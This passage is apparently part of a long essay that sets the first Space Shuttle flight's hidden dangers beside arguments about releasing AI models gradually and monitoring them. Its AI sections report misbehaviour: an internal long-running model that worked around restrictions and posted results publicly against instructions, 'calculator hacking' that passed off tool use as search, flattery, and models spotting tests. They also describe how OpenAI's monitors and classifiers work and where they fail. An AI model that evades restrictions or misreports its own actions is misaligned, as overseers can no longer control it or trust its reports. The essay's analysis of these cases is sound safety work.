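Loren Shriver, a shuttle commander who had become a manager, said that an RTLS was too dangerous to test in flight but should work, judging by computer models and simulations. These views are compatible, because it makes sense to refuse to fly a manoeuvre for practice and still attempt it when the only alternative is to crash. Shriver's reliance on simulations was the weaker part of his case. O'Connor said that crews practising for the loss of two or three engines could land in the simulator, but the instructors would then tell them they had burned the wings off. Those aborts were more extreme than an RTLS, and the instructors caught the error because they knew the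 limits the crew had broken. An error in the simulation of backward flight through the engines' exhaust would have been much harder to spot.

Crippen later offered to try an RTLS on another flight, and NASA refused. Waiting would have avoided one problem with doing it on STS-1. After a few flights, engineers knew how the boosters and engines behaved and how the orbiter glided, so the turn would have been the main new danger, and they would have had a better chance of working out why if it went wrong. But the turn would have been just as untried, and Crippen's willingness to fly it did not change how many crews the test could be expected to save.

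NASA also reduced the danger by making it less likely that a crew would need an RTLS. After it introduced transatlantic landings, a crew that lost an engine far enough into the climb could cross the ocean instead of turning back. By the mid-1990s NASA was running simulations to see whether crews could choose that option earlier in the climb. But if an engine failed soon after liftoff, an RTLS was still the planned way to get the orbiter back to a runway.

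## What the first flight revealed, missed and proved

After Columbia landed, engineers spent months working out what had happened to it. They logged roughly 70 anomalies. Many were minor, but several could have destroyed the orbiter, and John Young did not hear about one of these until the 1990s.

STS-1 was a very large step for an experiment. Kenneth Iliff, a NASA engineer who analysed flight data, had earlier worked on the X-15, a rocket plane of the 1960s. *From Runway to Orbit* (Iliff and Peebles, 2004) describes how engineers raised the X-15's speed by about half a Mach number at a time, Mach 1 being the speed of sound. The Enterprise glides had reached only about Mach 0.7, but Columbia slowed from about Mach 28 to landing speed in a single descent.

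Engineers spent at least 25,000 hours testing the orbiter's shape in wind tunnels. But the fastest tunnel available to them reached only Mach 10, so they had to calculate what would happen at higher speeds.

### What the instruments recorded

Iliff believed that Columbia carried 10,000 to 12,000 sensors on its first flight. Researchers had asked for so many more that the shuttle could not have lifted off with all of them and their wiring. Panels of engineers spent years cutting the list and mostly kept the sensors that mattered for safety or the flight tests.

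The Development Flight Instrumentation weighed almost five tonnes and measured temperatures, surface pressures and accelerations around the vehicle. The smaller package, fixed to a wing spar, took 174 readings a second. But the orbiter recorded the position of its body flap only once a second. The flap, a panel under the main engines, helped hold the nose at the right angle. Iliff and his colleagues had asked for more frequent and finer readings, but programme managers considered the flap a minor trimming device and refused.

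During re-entry, engineers in California received nothing by radio until Columbia had slowed to about Mach 14. An announcer in Houston said a minute or two too early that contact was due, and Iliff spent that time staring at a chart recorder that did not move.

After the landing, copying the tapes and merging them with the radio data took several days. Engineers then discovered that the main recorder of the Development Flight Instrumentation held no data from re-entry. Iliff could not remember whether the tape had run out or tangled. The smaller package's own recorder worked, so engineers knew in detail how Columbia had moved at its highest speeds but had very little data on how hot it had become.

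Two sensors on one of the main engines also failed within about 90 seconds of liftoff because of vibration, which had already caused similar sensors to fail in ground firings. Data from the second flight, in November 1981, took so long to process that engineers could not thoroughly evaluate how the autopilot had performed before radio contact returned, according to the *STS 2 GNC Post Flight Report*.

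### The pressure wave at liftoff

When the boosters lit, their exhaust sent a pressure wave back up towards the orbiter. Engineers had expected the wave and estimated its strength from calculations and scale models. They also poured water onto the launch platform to absorb some of the energy. According to NASA's summary of the four test flights, the shock close to the boosters was up to four times as strong as predicted.

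The wave bent the whole vehicle. *STS-1 Forward RCS Oxidizer Tank Subsystem Failure Assessment* (Wu and Zipay, 2021) reports that accelerations in the cockpit swung between −2 g and +3.5 g, where 1 g is the normal pull of gravity. In the nose, six thin titanium struts held a tank containing about 660 kilograms of nitrogen tetroxide, which the steering thrusters burned with a hydrazine fuel. One strut buckled, and inspectors found it permanently bent after landing. Wu and Zipay calculated that a steady 5.37 g would have buckled it, but that bending it permanently took roughly twice that load. Two other struts may have buckled and sprung back, though nobody found any sign of this.

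According to NASA's summary, Columbia suffered no critical damage from the shock. A later study, *Nonlinear dynamic analyses of STS-1 forward RCS oxidizer tank structural failure*, concludes that the broken strut could have led to the loss of the crew and vehicle. Both may be right, because the tank stayed in place with one bent strut but might not have if two had bent.

The wave also pushed the body flap past the angle at which engineers would have expected its hydraulics to crack. Young later said that if he and Crippen had known, they would have climbed to a safe height and ejected, because landing without a working flap would have been extremely difficult. But the flap still worked, and the orbiter could land. An accurate live warning might have led them to abandon it and eject through the boosters' flames, which Crippen thought nobody could survive. More information during the flight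 would not necessarily have made it safer, because the crew had only this dangerous way to respond.

To deal with the wave before the second flight, engineers injected water into the exhaust just below the boosters' nozzles, stretched troughs of water across the openings in the platform, and stiffened the weakest struts with boron-epoxy strips. Microphones then recorded a much weaker shock on STS-2 and the flights after it. NASA had measured the fault, understood it and fixed it within seven months, as an instrumented first flight is meant to allow.

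### Missing tiles

When Young and Crippen opened the cargo bay doors in orbit, they saw gaps where insulating tiles had come off the engine pods near the tail, and a television camera showed the gaps to Houston. The missing tiles had not been treated to strengthen their bond with the orbiter, and no treated tile came off during the test flights.

Neither the crew nor the camera could see the tiles on the underside, which had to withstand much more heat. Iliff worried that a large group of them might be missing. The Air Force photographed Columbia with a reconnaissance satellite, and the pictures showed no serious damage. The satellite was so secret that only a few people at NASA knew about the attempt, and Iliff, who was not told, had to assume that somebody had looked.

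NASA replaced about 300 tiles before the next flight, though Lethbridge's *STS-1 Fact Sheet* lists only 16 lost and 148 damaged. NASA engineers blamed most of the damage on debris from the launch pad and on ice or insulation falling from the external tank. Crippen had seen white material coming off the tank and hitting the windows until the boosters separated.

### The first turn of re-entry

At about Mach 24, the autopilot rolled Columbia to one side so that the lift from its wings would not carry it back out of the atmosphere. The orbiter's nose swung from side to side for about 40 seconds, although engineers had expected a smooth roll.

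Columbia's nose swung more than 3 degrees to either side of its direction of travel, according to Iliff and Peebles, and up to 4 degrees in other accounts. The heat shield's designers had allowed for 1 degree of this sideslip. Beyond that limit, the hottest point moved from a carbon cap that could withstand about 1,650°C onto tiles that could withstand less. Columbia probably escaped a burn-through because the nose kept swinging back.

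The trouble came from the small thrusters near the tail that the autopilot used for steering. Engineers had correctly predicted how strongly the thrusters would roll the orbiter, but not in which direction. The exhaust disturbed the thin air flowing over the wing, and no wind tunnel could reproduce air at such low pressure. Iliff thought NASA could have lost Columbia if the prediction had been much further off, and probably would have lost it if the control system had been less sluggish.

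The body flap also had to move much further than engineers had expected. They had predicted an angle of 7 degrees, according to Iliff and Peebles, or 8 to 9 according to NASA. The autopilot lowered it to 16 or 14 degrees, depending on the source, to hold the nose steady. The flap's limit was 21 degrees. The calculations had treated air as a simple gas, but at those speeds the heat breaks its molecules apart, which changes how the air pushes on the vehicle.

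NASA mentions the flap in its summary but still says that Columbia flew "very reliably and in agreement with wind tunnel predictions". This is hard to reconcile with Iliff's account. Iliff published his memoir more than 20 years later, but he was among the first to analyse the data, whereas NASA wrote its summary to announce that the tests had succeeded.

Young's sideslip display went up to only 2.5 degrees, and the needle stuck at the limit on each side. He later said the swing had certainly got his attention. But Iliff did not remember the crew describing anything alarming at their debriefing, and in 2006 Young told collectSPACE that re-entry had been "a piece of cake".

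Crippen and Fred Haise had wanted a crew aboard to handle unforeseen problems like these, but the autopilot handled both by itself. An uncrewed Columbia would have revealed the same errors, provided it could land. The crews were more useful on the next three flights. NASA needed more than a year to correct the flight software, so pilots flew the first turn by hand, using a technique they had worked out in a simulator with the new data.

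### What the crew did not hear

Narrow strips called gap fillers sat between many of the tiles. One came loose on STS-1 and let hot gas into the right landing gear compartment, buckling its door. The compartment held the tyres, and Young said that all three hydraulic systems ran through it too. He thought that if it had become much hotter, "that would've finished us off".

NASA's engineers recorded the buckled door in their list of anomalies in 1981. Young told collectSPACE in 2006 that he had learned of it about ten years earlier. He was still head of the astronaut office when the engineers made their list, and he commanded Columbia again in 1983, apparently without knowing about the damage. No instrument could have fixed this, because the people who had the information did not pass it on to him.

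| Finding | What engineers expected | What happened | Who knew, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles on the engine pods | No losses | Tiles missing | The crew and Houston, soon after reaching orbit |
| Sideslip in the first turn | 1 degree at most | More than 3 degrees, perhaps 4 | Young during the turn, engineers days later |
| Body flap in re-entry | 7 to 9 degrees | 14 to 16 degrees | Engineers, days after landing |
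| Pressure wave | A much weaker shock | Up to four times the prediction | Engineers, after the flight |
| Strut in the nose | No damage | Permanently bent | Inspectors, after landing |
| Right landing gear door | No hot gas behind it | Buckled | Engineers after landing, Young in the 1990s |

Most of the serious findings came too late to help Young and Crippen. They mainly protected later crews.

The flight's official score looked much better than the table. Counts of the test objectives vary, but a common one is 113, all met. Across all four test flights, NASA counts more than 1,100 tests and data collections and says almost 95 per cent of the objectives were met. An objective such as a safe re-entry could count as met even if the orbiter had nearly burned through on the way down.

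### How dangerous the flight was

NASA managers and engineers had very different estimates of the risk before the first flights. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, quotes a *Florida Today* report that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. Formal analyses also differed widely. One by Wiggins gave between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and one by Weatherwax gave 1 in 35.

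Thirty years later, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used what NASA had learned from the whole programme to estimate how dangerous its earlier flights had been. It put the risk for STS-1 at about 1 in 12. *Florida Today*, describing NASA's study, gave 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16, but did not explain the difference. By either estimate, STS-1 was about ten times as dangerous as the engineers had thought and roughly ten thousand times as dangerous as the managers had thought.

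Hamlin made the estimate knowing which faults had killed two crews, and it is easy to give too much weight to something that has already happened. The shuttle's record provides a rough check. If the risk had been 1 in 12 on every flight, NASA would have had only about a 12 per cent chance of completing the 24 safe flights it made before losing Challenger. That probability is low, but not low enough to rule the figure out.

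Hamlin also found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not addressed the main causes of danger. It came down in steps, mostly after the two accidents. But late in the programme, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank, to comply with a workplace safety directive. More debris then hit the orbiter, and the estimated risk rose by about 80 per cent.

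### Dangers left out of the estimates

Engineers usually estimate the risk of a complicated machine by listing the ways it could fail, working out how likely each one is, and adding up the results. The total is too low if they miss a danger or underestimate its likelihood because nobody understands it yet. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, try to measure how much risk these totals usually leave out.

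For the shuttle, they took Hamlin's estimate for STS-1 and reduced the chances of debris strikes and booster failure to the levels that analysts gave them decades later. The result was meant to show what a careful analyst would have calculated if the two accidents had never happened. The risk fell from 1 in 12 to about 1 in 42, so these two causes, which almost nobody had taken seriously enough, accounted for roughly 70 per cent of the estimated danger. By the 25th flight, the actual risk was about five times what such an analyst would have predicted.

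Other machines show a similar gap. Benjamin and colleagues put the early risk of the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets at about ten times the known risk, and that of the American Atlas at about three times. A major study in the 1970s predicted one nuclear reactor meltdown in 20,000 years of operation, but the actual rate had been about one in 5,000. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the real risk of a new machine built in a hurry with new technology may be about five times the calculated risk.

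These multiples are only rough. The shuttle figure depends on two accidents, and even the highest estimate could omit a danger that never caused one. Benjamin and colleagues also show risk falling smoothly, halving about every 40 flights, while Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk fell in steps. The steps fit the history better, because flying makes a machine safer only when somebody finds a fault and fixes it.

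The dangers that Benjamin and colleagues studied often arose where parts affected each other in ways that nobody had designed. Tests on separate parts tend to miss such interactions, and most of NASA's tests before STS-1 flew in April 1981 were of this kind. Flights of the complete vehicle can reveal these interactions, but the researchers point out that such flights usually cost too much to repeat often enough to show that the risk is low.

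### The booster joints and the foam

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of the rings. NASA kept flying and found more erosion on later flights. On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through a booster joint on Challenger and burned towards the external tank. The tank ruptured 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died.

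The morning of Challenger's final launch was unusually cold, and the company that made the boosters later calculated that the joint had been at about −9°C. STS-1 lifted off in mild April weather, so its success showed little about how the joint would perform in the cold. On STS-4, a later flight in the test series, the parachutes on both boosters came off too early and the boosters sank, so engineers never got to inspect their joints for evidence that might have helped.

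STS-1 did give a warning about foam. Engineers knew from the flight that material was falling from the tank and damaging tiles. They removed some hardware on which ice formed, cleaned up the launch pad and stripped off a kind of insulation that kept coming loose from the boosters. They replaced fewer than 40 tiles after STS-4, compared with about 300 after STS-1. It must have looked as if they were solving the problem, but they were treating debris mainly as something that damaged tiles. In January 2003 a piece of foam from the tank made a hole in the front edge of Columbia's left wing. Hot gas entered the hole during re-entry on 1 February, and the orbiter broke apart, killing all seven people aboard.

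The danger from foam was therefore known but underappreciated. More sensors on STS-1 might have recorded more impacts, but someone would still have had to ask what a larger piece of foam could do to a wing.

Columbia still carried a sensor data recorder in 2003. Flight International reported that it logged 721 pressure, temperature and load sensors and that no other orbiter had one like it. Searchers found it intact in Texas, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume II* (2003) calls its readings invaluable for working out what had happened. Nobody on the ground could read them during the flight, so they could not help the crew.

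### Operational after four flights

After STS-1, NASA tested the shuttle in smaller steps. The greatest air pressure on the vehicle during that first ascent was 74 per cent of the operational limit. NASA raised this a little on each flight, to 86 per cent on STS-4. It also put the orbiter through longer periods of heat and cold, steeper re-entries and more demanding manoeuvres.

After STS-4 landed on 4 July 1982, NASA declared the shuttle operational, which meant payloads would now take priority over tests. No crew had yet let the autopilot fly all the way to touchdown, landed in a crosswind or walked in space from a shuttle. The heaviest cargo so far had been about 11 tonnes, and NASA eventually wanted to carry more than 29. It planned to keep testing on operational flights, but with larger crews and customers' satellites aboard.

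Four flights were enough to find and fix a good many faults. They were far too few to show that the shuttle was safe.

### What a safe flight proves

Suppose someone in April 1981 thought the risk on each flight was equally likely to be 1 in 12 or 1 in 100. About 92 per cent of flights would succeed at the higher risk and 99 per cent at the lower, so each safe flight should shift that person's opinion slightly towards the lower risk.

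More exactly, after *n* safe flights the chance that the higher risk is the true one is

(11/12)ⁿ ÷ ((11/12)ⁿ + (99/100)ⁿ).

| Safe flights in a row | Chance that the risk is 1 in 12 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 48% |
| 4 | 42% |
| 24 | 14% |
| 39 | Just under 5% |

The landing of STS-1 should hardly have changed anyone's mind about the shuttle's risk. Someone who thought the chance of losing the crew was equally likely to be 1 in 12 or the managers' 1 in 100,000 would still have given the higher figure a 48 per cent chance after the landing. When NASA declared the shuttle operational, its flight record was still almost no help in distinguishing a vehicle that would kill a crew every dozen flights from one that would do so every hundred. The same is true of any short run of successes, including a limited preview of an AI model in which nothing goes badly wrong.

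By January 1986, after 24 safe flights, that person could reasonably have been fairly confident that the risk was the lower one. The loss of Challenger would have raised the probability that it was the higher one, 1 in 12, from 14 per cent to 57 per cent. An accident is more than eight times as likely at the higher risk as at the lower, so one accident would have outweighed all 24 safe flights.

The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same and that the flights are similar. It also counts only whether the crew came home, though engineers knew much more. Suppose that, among flights that land safely, a bent strut and a wild swing at Mach 24 are twice as likely to occur together on the more dangerous shuttle as on the safer one. Someone who learned that STS-1 had landed safely after both should then have raised the chance of the higher risk from 50 per cent to about 65. The factor of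 two is invented, but engineers should still have concluded that the first flight had been more dangerous than they had believed, even though they could use its data to make the next one safer.

An uncrewed STS-1 would have proved no more than the crewed flight did. A safe landing would still have reduced the probability that the higher risk was the true one to only 48 per cent. But engineers could have discovered the pressure wave, the wrong thruster predictions and the hot gas behind the door without endangering Young and Crippen. They would probably still have missed the weakness in the booster joints, because it depended partly on cold weather, and they might have misjudged the foam as they did after the crewed flight.

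Several uncrewed flights would have been more likely to expose the rarer faults. Benjamin and colleagues give the example of Thor, an American rocket that failed in five of its first ten launches. Engineers replaced its unreliable parts when they developed Delta from it, and by Delta's first flight they had found most of the hidden dangers. They could learn from failed launches because they had many rockets and nobody aboard them, whereas NASA had only Columbia.

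## The case for releasing an AI system and watching it closely

After Columbia's first flight, NASA had to wait seven months to fly it again. An AI developer that releases a model can see it used more in a day than testers could use it in years, so some developers regard real use as the best test available, provided they watch it closely enough.

The best-known version of this argument is what OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls iterative deployment, its policy of releasing a model, studying how people use it and applying what it learns to the next one. In an early statement of the policy, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one, because people could work out what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any mental task at least as well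 as a person. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), its chief executive, Sam Altman, recalled that the policy had been controversial at first, but he now considered it one of the company's best decisions and said it had become the industry standard.

The policy depends on the belief that AI will progress gradually. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, OpenAI says it now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, each similar enough to the last for the lessons to carry over. It had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, people could have learned little about AGI from weaker systems, and the safest course was to treat each system with more caution than it seemed to need, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Someone who still expects a jump has much less reason to accept the policy.

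### Why real use might make AI safer

Users can run into failures that testers didn't think to look for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a person who asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete some data. The request didn't say whether to clear a few cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed the rows, without asking or suggesting a backup, and the mistake came to light only when the user ran the code and complained. A tester could have found the same fault only by thinking of that ambiguous request.

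OpenAI also expects society to cope better with several small changes than with one large one. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that people need time to understand and integrate each new level of capability. As models get better at finding security holes, for example, he wants defenders to use them to repair important software quickly. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* compares AI with the car, which became broadly beneficial only because societies added seat belts and other protections. But people were slow to adapt to the car. The United States did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, sixty years after Ford began selling the Model T, whereas AI developers release new models every few months.

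Holding a model back also has drawbacks. In June 2026 OpenAI began a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models at the US government's request. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company objected to making such arrangements permanent because they keep the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

An unreleased model may still cause harm, because the developer's staff may be using it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a frontier model evaluator, warns that internal use could pose unacceptable risks of misuse or misalignment, where a model behaves in ways that conflict with what people intend. If a company kept several generations of models to itself, outsiders would eventually face all the changes at once. However, METR's remedy is for developers to disclose their rules for internal use and give whistleblowers much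 stronger protection. Outsiders could then learn about a hidden capability without the model being released, so this argument supports openness more than release.

The best evidence that developers can learn how to make a model safer by watching it in use comes from a model that the public did not have. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes OpenAI's limited internal trial of a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI's tests had not caught the problem.

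OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that followed whole sequences of actions instead of judging each one separately. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. Several weeks after restoring limited access, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

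Between the first and second shuttle flights, NASA dealt with the pressure wave at liftoff in much the same way. But OpenAI relied on its own staff to expose the faults, so the episode is much stronger evidence for limited, closely watched use than for giving a model to everyone.

OpenAI has become more cautious as its models have improved. In early 2025 it already accepted that a future model might be too risky for general release, and that it might then restrict the model to trusted users or release only tools the model had developed. Altman wrote in his principles of April 2026 that iterative deployment is not the company's only safety strategy. In September, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress". He said the company had required its new model, Astra,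 to pass an alignment evaluation before wider internal use.

In November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable AI should become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wanted developers to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Someone who accepts that condition no longer treats release as a complete substitute for earlier tests.

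### How developers watch a model in use

Monitoring starts with a log, in which the developer records users' requests, the model's responses and the model version. If the model works as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself, the developer also needs to log its actions.

Automatic classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, can then check far more of this material than people could. During the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI's classifiers looked for misuse in biology and hacking while the model was writing. In higher-risk cases, an alarm could pause the answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation, and the system withheld the answer if the larger model judged it forbidden. An alarm could also lead to a review of the user's other conversations, because an attacker and a defender may ask the same question about a software flaw.

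*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of checks OpenAI runs on its internal traffic. Simple probes read the activity inside the model, a second model reviews the first model's behaviour, and automated investigators look into suspicious cases before people respond.

Classifiers mostly detect the kinds of problems that people have specified in advance. Sheahan tried a less direct method, using other AI models to find points in past ChatGPT conversations where a user's mood got worse and to judge whether ChatGPT had caused it. Conversations found this way were about twice as likely as others to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one case, a user waited for hours because ChatGPT had promised to work in the background and deliver the result later, which it could not do.

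More capable models made better judges, so this tool should improve as AI does. But it is weakest where a harmful answer pleases the user. For example, a model that flatters people too much, as a version of GPT-4o did in 2025, may improve their mood even when its answers harm them.

Analysts also have to protect users' privacy. For a study of ChatGPT traffic published in June 2026, OpenAI automatically removed identifying details, used conversations only from people who allowed it, and reported only totals. It also left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software that connects directly to its models. The study could therefore miss faults in companies' automated systems, which could do more damage than faults in a chat.

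A developer can compare two versions of a model by giving each to a random group of users. Random assignment matters because people who choose a new model may also ask it harder questions. The groups have to be large if the fault is rare. Suppose the old version misleads users in 10 conversations out of 100,000 and the new one in 15. The developer would need nearly 800,000 conversations from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test.

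Sheahan also compared GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 using everyday conversations. The judges found fewer untrue statements but more problems with tone in GPT-5's responses than in GPT-4o's. Sheahan does not mention assigning users at random, so some of the difference may be due to who used each model and what they asked.

Users and outside researchers can also report faults directly. OpenAI has a process for reproducing and fixing newly discovered jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), and it adds them to later tests. In September 2026 it announced a framework for reporting model misalignment and published its first six reports, which let other developers learn from the same faults.

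These instruments protect people only if somebody acts on the readings. A developer can set thresholds in advance for blocking an answer, investigating an account or withdrawing the model, so that staff do not have to decide on them in an emergency. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, it explained what would lead it to block an answer or investigate an account, but did not say how many failures would lead it to withdraw the model.

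### Forecasting failures from old conversations

Developers can also use conversations with one model to test the next. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took about 1.3 million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5 series from between August 2025 and March 2026. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and discarded the old model's reply. A newer model then wrote its own reply, and an automatic grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the newer model's release, the researchers ran the same checks on its real conversations to see how accurately the test had predicted its behaviour.

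The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results from real use, although they had updated the method after the model came out. They made the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight.

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes, in which a kind of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got 7 right. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's plainer account of the study, reports that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, such a forecast would be 15 or about 7.

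But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate on average than a much simpler forecast that nothing would change from the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

The researchers' worst forecast was for a fault they call calculator hacking, in which the model used a web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. They blamed most of their large errors on differences between the simulated system and the real one, and thought engineers could reduce those differences. Calculator hacking had first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a simulation run afterwards showed that the method would have caught it before that release. This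 is encouraging, but it is evidence from only one, fairly common fault.

Replaying real conversations also reduced evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently. When asked to sort records of its own work into tests and real use, GPT-5.2 labelled as tests 5.4 per cent of the real conversations, 5.1 per cent of the simulated ones and almost all of the conventional tests.

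Outsiders usually can't see a company's private conversations with users, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, so outside researchers could still learn something useful from public data.

The study supports both sides of the argument about release. Its forecasts depended on logs from earlier releases, but with those logs OpenAI can find many common faults before it exposes anyone to the next model. Shuttle pilots similarly used data from STS-1 to practise the first turn of re-entry in a simulator.

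Old conversations are less useful for forecasting when a model can do something new, because people have not yet asked for it. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their forecasts would remain accurate after a sudden change in what models can do. OpenAI adds that the method cannot be expected to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

### Users as crew

Fred Haise and Robert Crippen argued that people aboard the shuttle could deal with problems nobody had foreseen. A pilot could take over from Columbia's autopilot. Users of an AI model can help by trying varied things and reporting what went wrong, but they cannot take control of it. Someone who gets a dangerous answer from a chatbot can only ignore it, ask again or complain.

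People who use long-running agents have a little more control. OpenAI's newer monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews what the agent has done and decides whether it should continue. This is something like a pilot's authority, but it covers only one session, not the model's other copies. It also depends on the user understanding the alarm well enough not to dismiss it.

Users contribute most through their numbers. Suppose a limited preview produces 10,000 conversations a day and general availability produces 50 million. The average wait for the first case of a fault would then be:

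| How often the fault occurs | Limited preview | General availability |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 conversations | 1 day | 17 seconds |
| Once in 1 million | 100 days | 29 minutes |
| Once in 10 million | 2 years and 9 months | About 5 hours |

The last row is the strongest argument for a wide release. A small preview would probably end before the rarest fault appeared, and a simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10 per cent chance of containing it. NASA could never gather experience of the shuttle nearly as fast as a wide release gathers experience of an AI system.

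The first row, however, favors the preview. The preview would reveal the common fault within about a day, and if the developer took another day to respond, roughly one more person would run into it. After a general release, the same delay would expose about 5,000 people. Both releases need about 10,000 conversations to produce the first case, so the general release would only reveal the fault sooner.

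A fault can also occur without anyone noticing it. At 50 million conversations a day, the rarest fault in the table would occur about five times daily, and a classifier that wrongly flagged one conversation in 1,000 would raise 50,000 false alarms. Even if it caught all five real cases, reviewers would still have to find them among the false alarms.

### The public as the test crew

The main objection to releasing a system and watching it closely is that it makes the public a test crew, and many users, unlike Young and Crippen, did not volunteer.

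Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thought its 2025 statement on safety subtly tipped the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). That would be a poor rule for a first release, because the evidence often comes from people who have already been exposed. OpenAI also earns money when people use its models, and most of the evidence for its policy comes from its own researchers. These are reasons to check its argument carefully, as with the astronauts who lobbied to fly, but they do not make it wrong.

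Defenders of the policy reply that developers must accept small, reversible errors in order to learn, and that a developer who waits for certainty will meet the same errors later in a more powerful model. Altman wrote that OpenAI would "not get everything right" but would "learn quickly and course-correct". This trade-off is reasonable when a chatbot repeats a question too often or invents a delivery time. It was worse for the person who lost a spreadsheet, although later users may have benefited.

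The reply fails for errors that nobody can undo. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, the long-running model got around its restrictions and posted a result on a public website, although it had been told to share it only on the company's messaging system. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but several outsiders had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The result was a harmless improvement in training a small language model, but if the post had contained private data, closing it would not have undone the leak.

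Quick correction also does not always fix the cause. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the commentator thezvi gave OpenAI credit for taking the model out of use, but warned that a developer who keeps patching symptoms without finding the underlying problem is "sitting on a time bomb". NASA made much the same mistake with the foam from the shuttle's tank.

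## The case for widening access in steps

Developers often can't undo the harm a model does, but they can limit how many people it harms by giving it to a small group first. If the group runs into a serious fault, developers can fix the model or hold it back before anyone else uses it. Engineers used the same reasoning when they raised the X-15 rocket plane's speed a little at a time.

Developers have released AI models in steps since at least 2019, though the steps have differed. Some developers gave more people access at each step. Others began with a weaker model, or with safeguards that blocked more requests than later ones did.

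### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's staff worried that people would use it to invent news stories, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI responded by releasing four versions over nine months. The smallest, with 124 million parameters (weights), came out in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. The larger versions generally wrote more coherently.

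OpenAI released a more capable version of GPT-2 at each step, but the audience stayed the same because anyone could download each one. Only a few outsiders got the larger versions early. Research groups at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, Oregon and Texas at Austin studied how people might misuse the model, how readers responded to its text, how biased it was and whether anyone could detect its writing.

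OpenAI couldn't see what people did with their copies of GPT-2, so its staff watched websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate movements. They found some talk of misusing the model, mostly among people who knew little about machine learning, and this talk had declined by mid-May. They saw no clear sign of anyone sharing malicious code. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that governments and skilled criminals would be much harder to observe.

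In August OpenAI said that a finding by one of its partners, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, might change its plan to release the full model. This made the release a graduated test in principle, though OpenAI didn't say how serious the finding or misuse would have to be.

When Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, in order of size. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. But the Middlebury group had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detector recognised only about 95 per cent of the full model's text. In August OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector would probably need at least 99.9 per cent accuracy.

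OpenAI released the full model anyway. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By August its staff had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other organisations had released larger models, so withholding the full model would have protected hardly anyone. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that other developers could learn from a complete example of a staged release.

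The title of The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) suggests that not everyone had taken the warnings seriously. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), OpenAI's approach caused debate, but some researchers recommended it.

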